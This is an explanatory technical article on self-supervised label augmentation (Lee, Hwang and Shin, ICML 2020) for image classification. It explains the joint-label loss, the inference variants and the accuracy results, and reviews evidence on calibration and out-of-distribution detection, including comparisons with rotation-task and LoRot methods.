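# Self-supervised label augmentation (Lee, Hwang and Shin, ICML 2020) and its effect on reliability

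## How SLA trains a classifier and makes predictions

Self-supervised label augmentation (SLA) is a method for training image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "cat" and "dog". An ordinary classifier learns to predict only the class. SLA transforms each training picture, usually by rotating it, and trains the classifier to predict the class and the transformation together as one joint label. For example, a picture of a cat rotated by 90° has the label (cat, 90°). Lee, Hwang and Shin presented the method at ICML 2020 in *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations*. The first preprint, from October 2019, had the title "Rethinking Data Augmentation: Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation".

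Lee, Hwang and Shin designed SLA to improve accuracy, and that is what they measured. They did not test whether the classifier's confidence is well calibrated, or whether its output can be used to detect images unlike any in the training data. The calibration results that people often link to SLA come from CSI (contrasting shifted instances), a later method from Shin's group that reuses joint labels.

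### Classifiers and rotation prediction

A neural-network classifier works in two stages. Most of the network turns the picture into a list of numbers, its features, written z below. The last layer then holds one list of weights for each class, multiplies it with the features and adds up the products, which gives each class a score. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

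σᵢ(z; u) = exp(uᵢ·z) / Σₖ exp(uₖ·z)

Here uᵢ is the list of weights for class i. Scores of 2 for cat and 0 for dog become probabilities of 88% and 12%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 10 give the same result. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy (CE), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. If the model assigns 88% to cat and the picture shows a cat, the CE is 0.13. If the picture shows a dog, the same output gives a CE of 2.13.

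In self-supervised learning, a program makes the correct labels from the picture itself, whereas people usually supply them. SLA mostly uses a task from *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018), in which Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis turned pictures by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to recognise the angle. They argued that a network can hardly do this without first learning to locate the object, recognise its type and relate its pose to the way such objects usually stand. A computer makes these quarter turns by flipping and transposing the grid of pixels, which leaves no blurring that would reveal the angle. Because people tend to photograph things upright, the angle is usually unambiguous, except for round objects.

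Gidaris and colleagues tried other sets of angles on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Classifiers built on features learned from four angles reached 89.1% accuracy, against 88.5% with eight angles and 87.5% with the better of two pairs. Training also worked better when they fed the network all four copies of a picture at once instead of one copy at a random angle. SLA also feeds the network all the copies of a picture at once.

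Rotation prediction is still in use. *V-GIFT* (2026) poses it to vision-language models as a question with four permitted answers, and *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) uses rotation to adapt multimodal language models to each test input. SLA works with any small set of transformations, and Lee and colleagues also tried the six possible orders of the red, green and blue channels.

### Calibration and out-of-distribution detection

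A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Take 100 predictions, each made with 90% confidence, of which 80 are right. The classifier is overconfident by ten percentage points. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, computed by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence:

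ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Bin b holds n_b of the n predictions. If the same classifier makes another 100 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, that bin has no gap, and the ECE over all 200 is five points. A lower ECE is better. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes that ECE also depends on the number of bins and how the predictions are spread across them, so small differences between papers may mean little.

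Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of a 110-layer network was substantially higher than its accuracy. Their explanation is relevant to SLA, which also trains with cross-entropy. A network that already classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence in them, even after its probabilities have stopped being realistic on new pictures. Later architectures only partly correct this overconfidence, according to *V-ECE* (2026).

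Calibration in this sense applies to pictures like those the classifier trained on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data, such as a landscape shown to an animal classifier. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that raw confidence can be misleading for such inputs. In one example, a handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But unfamiliar inputs tended to get lower confidence than familiar ones, and a detector can use that difference.

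The standard measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. Ties count half (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). If two familiar pictures score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture are in the right order, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. Using confidence alone as the score, Hendrycks and Gimpel reached 95% when distinguishing CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of scenes.

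A good AUROC is not evidence of good calibration. Halving every confidence leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but may make the ECE much worse.

### What goes wrong with one class label for all rotations

Before SLA there were two obvious ways to use rotated pictures when human labels were already available. Data augmentation (DA) adds the rotated copies to the training set under their original class. Let y be the correct class, M the number of transformations (counting "leave it alone" as the first) and zⱼ the features of the copy under transformation j. Then

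DA loss = (1/M) Σⱼ CE(σ(zⱼ; u), y)

Multi-task learning (MT) keeps this and adds a second classifier on the same features, with its own weights v, which predicts the transformation:

MT loss = (1/M) Σⱼ { CE(σ(zⱼ; u), y) + CE(σ(zⱼ; v), j) }

Researchers had already used MT with self-supervised tasks in semi-supervised learning and in training image generators.

In both formulas, the class term has the same target y for every j. The loss is lowest when the class prediction is the same at every angle, so training pushes the classifier to be insensitive to rotation. This kind of insensitivity is useful for mirror images or slightly shifted crops, since a cat facing the other way is still a cat, but rotation can change what a picture means.

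Suppose a handwritten 6 turned by 180° matches a 9 pixel for pixel, and both digits are equally common. Under DA, the shape "9" is then labeled 9 when it comes from an upright 9 and 6 when it comes from an upside-down 6. The best the classifier can do is give each label 50%, even for ordinary upright nines. Better features cannot help, because identical pixels produce identical features. MT has the same problem. Its second classifier learns that the picture is either upright or upside down, but the class prediction cannot use this.

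Photographs of animals or cars are a less extreme case. But a network still has to use capacity to represent upside-down cars the same way as upright ones, even though it may never be given an upside-down car in use. Lee and colleagues measured lower accuracy when they imposed this invariance on ordinary photographs.

### The joint label

SLA replaces the class label with the pair (class, transformation). Ten classes and four rotations give 40 joint labels, each with its own list of weights wᵢⱼ, and a single softmax runs over all of them:

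ρᵢⱼ(z; w) = exp(wᵢⱼ·z) / Σₖₗ exp(wₖₗ·z)

SLA loss = (1/M) Σⱼ CE(ρ(zⱼ; w), (y, j))

For the ambiguous 9, the joint classifier learns to put half its probability on (9, 0°) and half on (6, 180°), because both are sensible readings of the shape. When it later classifies an unrotated image of that shape, the 180° labels don't apply. Only (9, 0°) still has any probability, so the classifier predicts 9 with full confidence.

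DA and MT are both special cases of this loss. Suppose each joint weight list is a sum of a class part and a transformation part, wᵢⱼ = uᵢ + vⱼ. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the numerator becomes exp(uᵢ·z) × exp(vⱼ·z). The denominator splits in the same way, into Σₖ exp(uₖ·z) times Σₗ exp(vₗ·z). The joint softmax therefore factorises:

ρᵢⱼ(z; w) = σᵢ(z; u) × σⱼ(z; v)

The negative logarithm of the product is the sum of two cross-entropies, one for the class and one for the transformation. Averaging this sum over the M copies gives the MT loss.

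Now drop the transformation part as well, so that wᵢⱼ = uᵢ. Each class has the same score under every transformation, the denominator counts every class M times, and ρᵢⱼ = σᵢ(z; u) / M. It follows that

SLA loss = DA loss + log M

With four rotations, the constant is about 1.39, which is the loss from guessing the angle at random. It doesn't depend on the model's weights, so training proceeds just as it would under DA.

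Without these constraints, SLA can draw the line between cats and dogs differently for upright and sideways pictures, because it has a separate pair of weight lists for each angle. Under DA or MT, the score difference between cat and dog is (u_cat − u_dog)·z, with the same weights at every angle. The SLA loss for one copy splits into a part for recognising the transformation and a part for recognising the class *given* the transformation. The MT loss also has two parts, but its class part cannot depend on which transformation was applied. For the ambiguous 9, the lowest possible loss is 1.39 (log 2 twice over) under MT and 0.69 under SLA.

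Every solution open to MT is also open to SLA, so the best training loss under SLA can never be worse than under MT. Lee and colleagues therefore describe SLA's objective as easier to optimise. This argument covers only training loss, and accuracy on new images has to be measured. MT's constraint is also sometimes correct. Overhead images of the ground, for example, have no natural upright, and *Component Pooling Trained Across Orientations for Few-Shot Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) describes a classifier for such images that is deliberately trained to give the original and a randomly rotated copy the same class label.

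Lee and colleagues report that the extra labels increase the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by about 0.4% for ResNet-32, a 32-layer network. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced this family of networks, describes ResNet-32 as having about 460,000 parameters and a last layer that takes 64 features as input. For ten classes, that layer needs 640 weights and ten offsets, or 650 parameters, while 40 joint labels need 2,600. The difference of 1,950 is 0.42% of the network's parameters, which matches the reported figure. The percentage is higher with more classes. With 100 classes and four rotations, the increase is 19,500 parameters, or about 4%.

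The change to the code is also small. An existing training program needs only the rotated copies, the new label numbers and a wider last layer. In the PyTorch listing that accompanies the paper, the joint label for class i and transformation j is M × i + j, with classes and transformations both counted from zero. Cat is class 3 in CIFAR-10, so a cat rotated by 90° gets the label 4 × 3 + 1 = 13. Dividing 13 by four gives the class (3) as the quotient and the rotation (1) as the remainder.

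### From joint scores to a class prediction

Whoever uses the classifier wants one of ten classes, and has no interest in 40 pairs. The transformation is already known, because the program either left the picture alone or turned it itself. So it keeps only the scores that belong to that transformation and applies softmax to those:

P(i | zⱼ, j) = exp(wᵢⱼ·zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(wₖⱼ·zⱼ)

Adding up each class's probability over all rotations would look like a natural alternative, but it would bring the 6-and-9 problem straight back.

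Single inference (SLA+SI) applies this formula to the untransformed picture and takes one pass through the network, like an ordinary classifier. It also discards information. For example, the network might put nearly all its joint probability on 90° labels for an upright picture. This could be a sign that the picture is odd, but the class confidence would not show it.

Aggregated inference (SLA+AG) uses every copy. The program makes all M versions of the test picture, reads off from each the class scores that match its transformation, averages them and applies softmax to the averages:

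sᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·zⱼ

P_agg(i | x) = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

This works much like an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained models, except that one network makes all the predictions. It requires M passes through the network per test picture, or four for rotations.

To avoid paying it every time, Lee and colleagues borrowed from distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, had compressed the knowledge of an ensemble into a single model that is cheaper to run. In SLA the teacher and the pupil share one network, hence self-distillation (SLA+SD). An extra classifier, with an ordinary set of class weights u, sits on the features z₁ of the untransformed picture, and the loss has three terms:

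SLA+SD loss = SLA loss + KL(P_agg ‖ σ(z₁; u)) + β × CE(σ(z₁; u), y)

The SLA loss trains the joint classifier as before. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the extra classifier's probabilities are from the aggregated ones, and is zero when they match. Training treats the aggregated prediction as a fixed target in this term. The last term is cross-entropy against the human label, weighted by β, which the user chooses. After training, the extra classifier alone makes the predictions, from one picture in one pass.

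All these variants take more computation to train than a plain classifier because each step processes M copies of every picture, as do DA and MT in the form given above. Training time may grow less than proportionally. In the remote-sensing work, adding one rotated copy lengthened a training step from 0.028 to 0.049 seconds on a single graphics card. Self-distillation adds almost no further computation, since the SLA loss already requires the features of every copy and the extra classifier is small, with 650 parameters for a ResNet-32 with ten classes.

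### A worked example

Take two classes, cat and dog, and two rotations, 0° and 90°. That makes four joint labels. The test picture shows a cat.

The upright copy gets a score of 2 for (cat, 0°) and 0 for (dog, 0°). Its scores for the two 90° labels are not used. Single inference gives cat a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. The rotated copy gets 1 for (cat, 90°) and 0 for (dog, 90°), which alone would give cat a probability of 73%. Aggregated inference averages the scores, not the percentages. Cat averages (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 and dog averages 0, so the probability of cat is e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + 1), or 82%.

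Both predictions are "cat", so accuracy on this picture is the same, but averaging lowers the confidence from 88% to 82%. If the classifier is right on 82% of similar pictures, the single prediction is overconfident and averaging corrects it. If it is right on 88%, averaging makes it underconfident. Averaging can also raise confidence. If the rotated copy had scored (3, 0), the aggregated confidence would have been 92%.

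Self-distillation can produce a third confidence. Suppose the same picture, with its label "cat", is in the training set. With β = 0, the loss pushes the extra classifier towards the aggregated prediction of 82%. With β = 1, the sum of the distillation and label terms is lowest when the classifier gives "cat" 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%. One network can therefore produce three different confidences for the same correct answer, and an ECE measured for one way of predicting need not hold for the others.

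## Accuracy with full, scarce and imbalanced data

The three ways of predicting also differ in accuracy, which Lee and colleagues measured and mostly report as relative gains. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, aggregated inference raised accuracy from 68.27% to 74.14%, a gain of 5.87 percentage points, or 8.60% of the baseline's accuracy. The relative figure is always larger, and the difference is greatest where the baseline is weak.

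### Tests of the mechanism

The simplest test used linear classifiers, which work on weighted sums of raw pixel values, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A classifier separating upright 6s from upright 9s had an error of 0.2%. When the training set included rotated digits under their original labels, the error rose to 13%. With a separate label for each rotation, it was 1.1%. The effect of rotation depended on the pair of digits, as a linear classifier could still tell rotated 1s from rotated 9s, but not rotated 4s from rotated 9s.

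With shared labels, a linear classifier has only one flat boundary for all four angles. A deep network can learn curved boundaries, so rotation should harm it less. Lee and colleagues trained residual networks on photographs to measure the effect. The baseline was trained only on random crops and mirror images, and the other methods also used the rotated copies. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, and the last column averages the scores of four separately trained baseline networks.

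| Dataset | Baseline | DA | MT | SLA+SI | SLA+SD | SLA+AG | Four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.39 | 90.44 | 90.79 | 92.50 | 93.26 | 94.50 | 94.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.27 | 65.73 | 66.10 | 68.68 | 71.85 | 74.14 | 74.82 |
| tiny-ImageNet | 63.11 | 60.21 | 58.04 | 63.99 | 65.53 | 66.95 | 68.18 |

DA and MT lowered accuracy on every dataset. SLA with single inference beat the baseline by 0.11 to 0.88 points. On CIFAR-100 it beat DA by 2.95 points, but 2.54 of those points came from DA falling below the baseline. So for single inference on these datasets, joint labels help mostly by avoiding the loss of accuracy that DA and MT cause. The paper doesn't report the spread across the three runs, and a gain as small as 0.11 points could be chance.

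The training curves on CIFAR-100 also fit the explanation. DA had the largest gap between training and test accuracy. MT was less accurate than SLA on both the training and test images, as expected if its objective is harder to optimise.

A second research group, Yang, An and colleagues (2021), found the same order in *Hierarchical Self-supervised Augmented Knowledge Distillation* when they trained a larger network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100. The baseline reached 78.01% accuracy, DA 77.75% and joint labels 79.76%. DA lowered accuracy by only 0.26 points here, so the harm from forced invariance seems to vary a lot with the network. On tiny-ImageNet, DA lowered accuracy by 1.03 points and joint labels raised it by 2.12.

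### Where the gain arises

On CIFAR-100, nearly all of SLA's improvement comes from averaging over rotated copies at test time. Single inference accounts for 0.41 points of the 5.87-point gain, and averaging adds the other 5.46. Self-distillation keeps 3.58 points of the gain.

Averaging scores over any set of altered copies of a picture tends to help a little, so Lee and colleagues compared SLA with ten-crop, a common technique that averages the scores from ten crops. Ten-crop raised the CIFAR-100 baseline by 2.27 points, to 70.54%. SLA's aggregated inference gained more than twice as much with four passes instead of ten, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to the separate labels for each transformation.

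The comparison with four independent networks is more demanding. Both methods take four passes per test picture, but the four networks have 1.86 million parameters in total, while the SLA network has 0.46 million. SLA was 0.14 points more accurate on CIFAR-10, 0.68 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 and 1.23 points less accurate on tiny-ImageNet. Combining the two methods, by using four SLA networks that each use aggregated inference, gave 76.40% accuracy on CIFAR-100 but took 16 passes per picture.

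CUB200 contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird, Stanford Dogs covers dog breeds, and iNaturalist has 8,142 classes of living things. ImageNet is a standard large collection with 1,000 classes. Accuracies are again in per cent.

| Dataset | Baseline | SLA+SI | SLA+SD | SLA+AG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 54.24 | 60.85 | 62.54 | 64.41 |
| Stanford Dogs | 60.62 | 65.67 | 66.55 | 68.70 |
| ImageNet | 75.16 | 75.81 | 76.17 | 77.16 |
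| iNaturalist | 57.12 | 61.31 | 61.52 | 62.97 |

On CUB200, single inference gained 6.61 points, about two thirds of the 10.17 points gained with aggregated inference. Single inference does no averaging, so the joint labels must have improved the network itself. One likely reason is that CUB200 has relatively few training images, so an extra task made from those images helps more. But bird species also differ in finer details than the classes of CIFAR-100 do, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

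The Stanford Dogs figure for aggregated inference is uncertain. The main paper gives 68.70%, but its appendix gives 67.03% for the same four rotations. The appendix figure is also the result for colour permutation, so it may be a copying error.

The ImageNet and iNaturalist results come from one training run each, which is weak evidence for the 0.65-point gain from single inference on ImageNet but stronger evidence for the 4.19-point gain on iNaturalist. The iNaturalist run also shows that the method works with 32,568 joint labels.

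SLA can be added to stronger training recipes, such as AutoAugment, which applies learned distortions to the training pictures, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes their labels. AutoAugment rotates pictures by at most 30 degrees, whereas SLA's smallest rotation is 90, so the two kinds of rotation aren't confused. With the WideResNet-40-2 network, adding SLA+SD to AutoAugment reduced the error on CIFAR-100 from 21.44% to 18.87%. With the larger PyramidNet200 and CutMix, the error fell from 14.47% to 12.24% on CIFAR-100 and from 2.88% to 1.80% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 change is 1.08 points, which is a 38% relative cut in errors or a 1.1% relative gain in accuracy.

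SLA+SD also improved accuracy after self-supervised pre-training. Lee and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on unlabeled CIFAR-10 images with SimCLR, then trained it with labels. SLA+SD raised this network's accuracy by 1.11 points, to 96.55%, and raised the accuracy of a network that started from random weights by 0.93 points.

### Few examples per class

If SLA helps most where pictures are scarce, shrinking a dataset should increase the gain. Lee and colleagues cut CIFAR-100 from its usual 500 training pictures per class to 250, 100, 50 or 25. SLA improved accuracy relative to the baseline by up to 37.5% with aggregation and up to 21.9% without it. A 37.5% relative gain would, for example, raise a baseline accuracy of 20% by 7.5 points, to 27.5%.

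Labelled data is even scarcer in few-shot learning. In an N-way K-shot task, a classifier gets K labelled pictures of each of N classes not seen in training, and must then sort new pictures into those classes. With M transformations, SLA turns this into an NM-way K-shot task. For example, four rotations turn a 5-way 5-shot task with 25 labelled pictures into a 20-way 5-shot task with 100. The classifier then averages its predictions over the rotated copies of each new picture and chooses among the original five classes. Self-distillation is hard to use here because its extra classifier would need weights for classes that were not in the training data.

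The experiments added SLA to two few-shot methods. ProtoNet assigns an image to the class whose examples have the closest average features, and MetaOptNet-RR fits a small linear classifier to the examples. Accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.9 points. The largest gain was for MetaOptNet-RR on 5-shot tasks from FC100, a benchmark made from CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 59.2% (a relative gain of 7.05%). The smallest was on 1-shot tasks from another benchmark, CIFAR-FS, where accuracy rose from 72.6% to 73.5% and the 95% confidence intervals (±0.7 points) overlap. These intervals reflect variation across 1,000 test tasks but not between training runs.

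On FC100 with ProtoNet, two ordinary augmentation methods, AutoAugment and ten-crop, each improved accuracy by less than 1%, while SLA added 2.5 points on 1-shot tasks and 3.2 on 5-shot tasks.

### Unequal numbers of examples

In an imbalanced dataset, some classes have far more training images than others. The imbalance ratio is the number of images in the most common class divided by the number in the rarest. At a ratio of 100 on CIFAR-100, the most common class has 500 images and the rarest has five.

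Lee and colleagues combined SLA+SD with ordinary training and with two methods designed for imbalance, including LDAM-DRW, which trains the classifier to keep a wider margin around rare classes. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, SLA+SD raised LDAM-DRW's accuracy from 42.04% to 45.53%. It improved ordinary training more, from 38.32% to 43.42%, which is higher than LDAM-DRW without SLA+SD. SLA+SD did better in all twelve comparisons in this experiment.

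SLA does not correct the imbalance. It makes four copies of every picture, so a class with 500 pictures gets 2,000 and a class with five gets 20, and the ratio is still 100. The gain most likely comes from better features. The results cover only overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the rare classes benefited more than the common ones.

On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10, LDAM-DRW was more accurate than ordinary training, at 58.71% to 55.70%. When both used SLA+SD, ordinary training was more accurate, at 60.79% to 59.89%.

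### Where SLA did not help

The paper says that SLA improves accuracy in all tested settings, but its tables contain exceptions. With colour permutation, SLA+SD lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.39% to 91.51%, and aggregated inference raised it only to 92.51%. Colour permutation did better on CUB200, where aggregated inference reached 61.10%, but four rotations reached 64.41% with fewer forward passes.

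On CUB200, training with three colour orders raised accuracy 2.23 points above the baseline with aggregated inference but lowered it by 1.33 points with single inference. The network had become worse at classifying ordinary pictures, and averaging predictions across the colour orders hid this loss. Anyone who trains with SLA and then predicts from single pictures should therefore measure single-inference accuracy separately.

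Adding more transformations also eventually stops improving accuracy. Combining four rotations with three colour orders gives 12 transformations, and using all six orders gives 24. On CUB200, aggregated inference reached 65.53% accuracy with 12 and 65.43% with 24. On Stanford Dogs, accuracy fell from 69.95% to 67.80%. Lee and colleagues suggest that training becomes too hard with so many labels. The larger set also doubles the computation needed for both training and aggregated inference.

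### Does extra computation explain the gains?

On CIFAR-100, SLA trains for the same number of steps as the baseline, but the rotated copies increase the number of images per step from 128 to 512. This fourfold increase in computation might by itself improve any network.

Data augmentation (DA) and multi-task learning (MT) process the same rotated copies as SLA for just as many steps, but are less accurate than the baseline. This is partial evidence that SLA's gain comes from its labels rather than from extra computation on rotated images alone.

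This does not fully settle the matter, because DA's extra computation may help while its forced invariance hurts, and the accuracy shows only the net effect. A cleaner control would give the baseline four ordinary crops of each picture per step, or train it for four times as long, but the paper includes neither. Such a baseline could plausibly match the 0.41 points that single inference gained on CIFAR-100, but I would be more surprised if it matched the 6.61 points on CUB200.

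The four independent networks are a fairer comparison, because training them takes about as many pictures in total as training one SLA network, and both approaches use four passes per test picture. The two approaches have similar accuracy, so for a given amount of computation, aggregated SLA mainly saves parameters, and self-distillation saves passes at test time.

*Knowledge Distillation Using Hierarchical Self-Supervision Augmented Distribution*, an extended version of the work by Yang and colleagues, describes networks with small extra branches that learn an additional task during training and are removed at test time. Across eight networks on CIFAR-100, the branches improved accuracy by an average of 1.6 points when they learned class and rotation as separate tasks, and by 4.15 points when they learned joint labels. For WideResNet-40-2, accuracy was 76.44% without branches, 78.53% with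 separate tasks and 80.90% with joint labels. Since the branches are otherwise alike, extra computation is unlikely to explain the difference between separate tasks and joint labels.

### Later uses of joint labels

Other researchers have used joint labels for knowledge distillation and image generation. Yang and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce a large network's joint-label probabilities at several depths, and beat the previous best distillation method by an average of 2.56 points on CIFAR-100. *Self-Supervised GANs with Label Augmentation* (Hou, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses joint labels in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes pictures and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminator predicts "real or fake" and the rotation as one label. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the Fréchet inception distance, a measure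 of how far generated pictures are from real ones, to 5.87, compared with 10.83 for a plain GAN and 7.52 for a GAN with a separate rotation task.

*PASS++* (2024) applies joint labels to class-incremental learning, where a network learns new classes in stages without keeping pictures of the old ones. It gives each rotation of a class its own label and averages over four rotated views at test time. In one experiment, a network trained on 40 CIFAR-100 classes sorted pictures from all 100 by their nearest class average. Joint labels raised overall accuracy from 45.16% to 54.42%. Accuracy fell slightly on the 40 original classes, from 66.40% to 65.64%, but rose from 31.00% to 46.93% on the 60 new ones. This fits the few-shot results, where SLA also helped with classes absent from training.

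To save computation, some researchers avoid processing every copy. *Non-exemplar class-incremental learning by random auxiliary class* (2024) applies one transformation, chosen at random from three, and adds class labels for the result. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (Honda, 2025) left out the four rotated views and still achieved state-of-the-art results on three datasets when the first stage contained few classes. Joint labels are therefore a useful option in this field, but the best results no longer require them.

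The 2026 work on multimodal language models uses plain rotation prediction, with no class in the label, so it does not test SLA. In *V-GIFT*, adding rotation questions equal to 1% of the training data raised the average score on four visual benchmarks from 57.8 to 58.2. *V-GIFT* also controls for extra training, which the SLA experiments do not. For a different model, 3% more training on ordinary examples changed the average from 65.7 to 65.6, while 3% more on a mixture of rotation and two other self-supervised tasks raised it to 66.9. *Learning from Another Angle* reports a gain of 2.00 points on the MMVet benchmark for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 42.60 to 44.60, but only 0.10 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

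## What has been measured about SLA's own reliability

*Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* reports only accuracies and error rates. Its appendices add experiments with larger sets of transformations, datasets with thousands of classes and SimCLR pre-training, as well as a comparison with ten-crop, but they don't report ECE or OOD detection. No later work appears to report ECE for SLA under any of its prediction methods. One group tested SLA's OOD detection in 2022, but only for the self-distilled version.

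### Why the accuracy gains don't settle calibration

Accuracy and calibration can change independently. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended as a correction, divides all of a classifier's scores by one constant T before softmax. The highest score stays the highest, so the predictions don't change, but the confidence does. If a classifier choosing between cat and dog scores cat 2 points higher, its confidence in cat is 88% with T = 1 and 73% with T = 2.

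Aggregated inference raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.27% to 74.14%, but Lee and colleagues don't report average confidence, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy could have shrunk or grown. The ECE is always at least as large as this gap. Suppose the baseline's average confidence was 80%, making it overconfident by about 12 points. With aggregated inference, the gap would shrink to about 6 points if average confidence stayed at 80%, but grow to about 16 if it rose to 90%.

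Averaging predictions over the rotated copies can lower confidence while raising accuracy, so a network that is well calibrated under single inference could become underconfident under aggregated inference. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that an ensemble of well-calibrated models need not be well calibrated, but in its own experiments, ensembles of three models were better calibrated than their members on shifted data. SLA's four predictions come from one network and probably share more of their errors, so I wouldn't assume the same benefit.

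Self-distillation trains the extra classifier on training pictures, where the network may already be nearly certain. So even if averaging lowers confidence on new pictures, the extra classifier may not show the same effect.

### The test of OOD detection

In *Tailoring Self-Supervision for Supervised Learning*, Moon, Kim and Heo (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well they distinguished CIFAR-10 test images from those of six datasets they had not been trained on. These include SVHN, which contains house numbers, and LSUN, which contains scenes. "FIX" marks corrected versions of two test sets, which come from the CSI paper.

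They compared SLA+SD with ordinary cross-entropy training and with the separate rotation task from *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019). They also tested two versions of their own method, LoRot. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AUROC, in per cent, over five runs.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Cross-entropy | SLA+SD | Rotation task | LoRot-I | LoRot-E |
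|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 84.6 ± 5.2 | 89.1 ± 4.4 | 96.1 ± 1.8 | 92.6 ± 2.1 | 94.4 ± 0.9 |
| LSUN | 90.9 ± 0.7 | 90.7 ± 1.3 | 97.3 ± 0.5 | 98.6 ± 0.7 | 98.7 ± 0.6 |
| ImageNet | 87.8 ± 1.4 | 89.8 ± 0.8 | 96.9 ± 0.9 | 98.0 ± 0.8 | 98.1 ± 0.5 |
| LSUN (FIX) | 84.3 ± 1.0 | 82.9 ± 1.6 | 91.0 ± 0.4 | 94.4 ± 0.9 | 94.1 ± 0.3 |
| ImageNet (FIX) | 85.3 ± 0.6 | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 91.8 ± 0.2 | 93.6 ± 1.0 | 93.1 ± 0.4 |
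| CIFAR-100 | 83.5 ± 0.5 | 83.6 ± 0.4 | 89.1 ± 0.4 | 90.1 ± 0.7 | 90.6 ± 0.3 |

Results on six test sets are at best weak evidence that SLA+SD improves OOD detection. It did better than cross-entropy on four and worse on two, averaging 87.0% against 86.1%. The largest gain was 4.5 points on SVHN, but results there varied so much between runs that the gain is only about one and a half times its standard error. Only the 2.0-point gain on ImageNet is more than twice its standard error, and the gain was 0.7 points on the corrected version of that test set.

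The rotation task averaged 93.7% and led SLA+SD by at least 5.5 points on every test set. It uses the same four rotations but trains the class classifier on upright pictures and a second classifier on rotated copies. Training therefore does not push the class classifier to become insensitive to rotation, a problem that SLA's joint labels address differently. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the rotation task with ordinary rotation augmentation on pictures corrupted by noise, blur and the like. Augmentation lowered average accuracy from 72.3% to 63.7%, while the rotation task raised it to 76.9%.

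Moon and colleagues used different detection scores for SLA+SD and LoRot. For SLA+SD, they used the softmax predictions directly. For LoRot, they used the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution over the classes. They say they chose the softmax score because it suited SLA+SD better, so the choice probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

Moon and colleagues did not test aggregated inference (SLA+AG), so the low scores apply only to SLA+SD, not to joint labels in general. SLA+AG might do better because the model's predictions for rotated copies of an unfamiliar picture may disagree, and SLA+SD cannot use that disagreement at test time.

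### LoRot, a rival that rotates part of the picture

LoRot, short for localizable rotation, rotates only a patch of each training image. LoRot-E divides the image into quadrants and rotates one of them by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A second classifier predicts the quadrant and the angle, so there are 16 possible labels. LoRot-I rotates a randomly placed square, at most half as wide as the image, and the second classifier predicts only the angle. In both versions, the main classifier learns the ordinary class from the same altered image.

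Moon and colleagues argue that classifiers tend to rely on the most distinctive part of an object, and that a puzzle in a random place makes the network learn other parts too. They also argue that rotating only part of a picture keeps it close to the pictures the classifier will be used on. To measure this closeness, they took a classifier trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and divided its accuracy on altered pictures by its accuracy on the originals. The ratio was 58% for whole-picture rotation, 94% for LoRot-I and 90% for LoRot-E.

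In the OOD test, both versions of LoRot beat SLA+SD on all six test sets, and beat the rotation task on all but SVHN. Moon and colleagues suggest that SVHN is harder for LoRot because rotating a patch of plain background changes nothing. LoRot also took less compute to train, processing 5 million images in total, against 20 million for SLA+SD.

The accuracy results are closer. The next table combines both papers' results for training sets with an imbalance ratio of 100. The papers used the same type of network and have identical baselines.

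| Dataset and training method | Alone | With SLA+SD | With LoRot-I | With LoRot-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 70.36 | 74.61 | 74.79 | 77.32 |
| CIFAR-10, LDAM-DRW | 77.03 | 80.24 | 81.13 | 81.82 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 38.32 | 43.42 | 39.42 | 41.99 |
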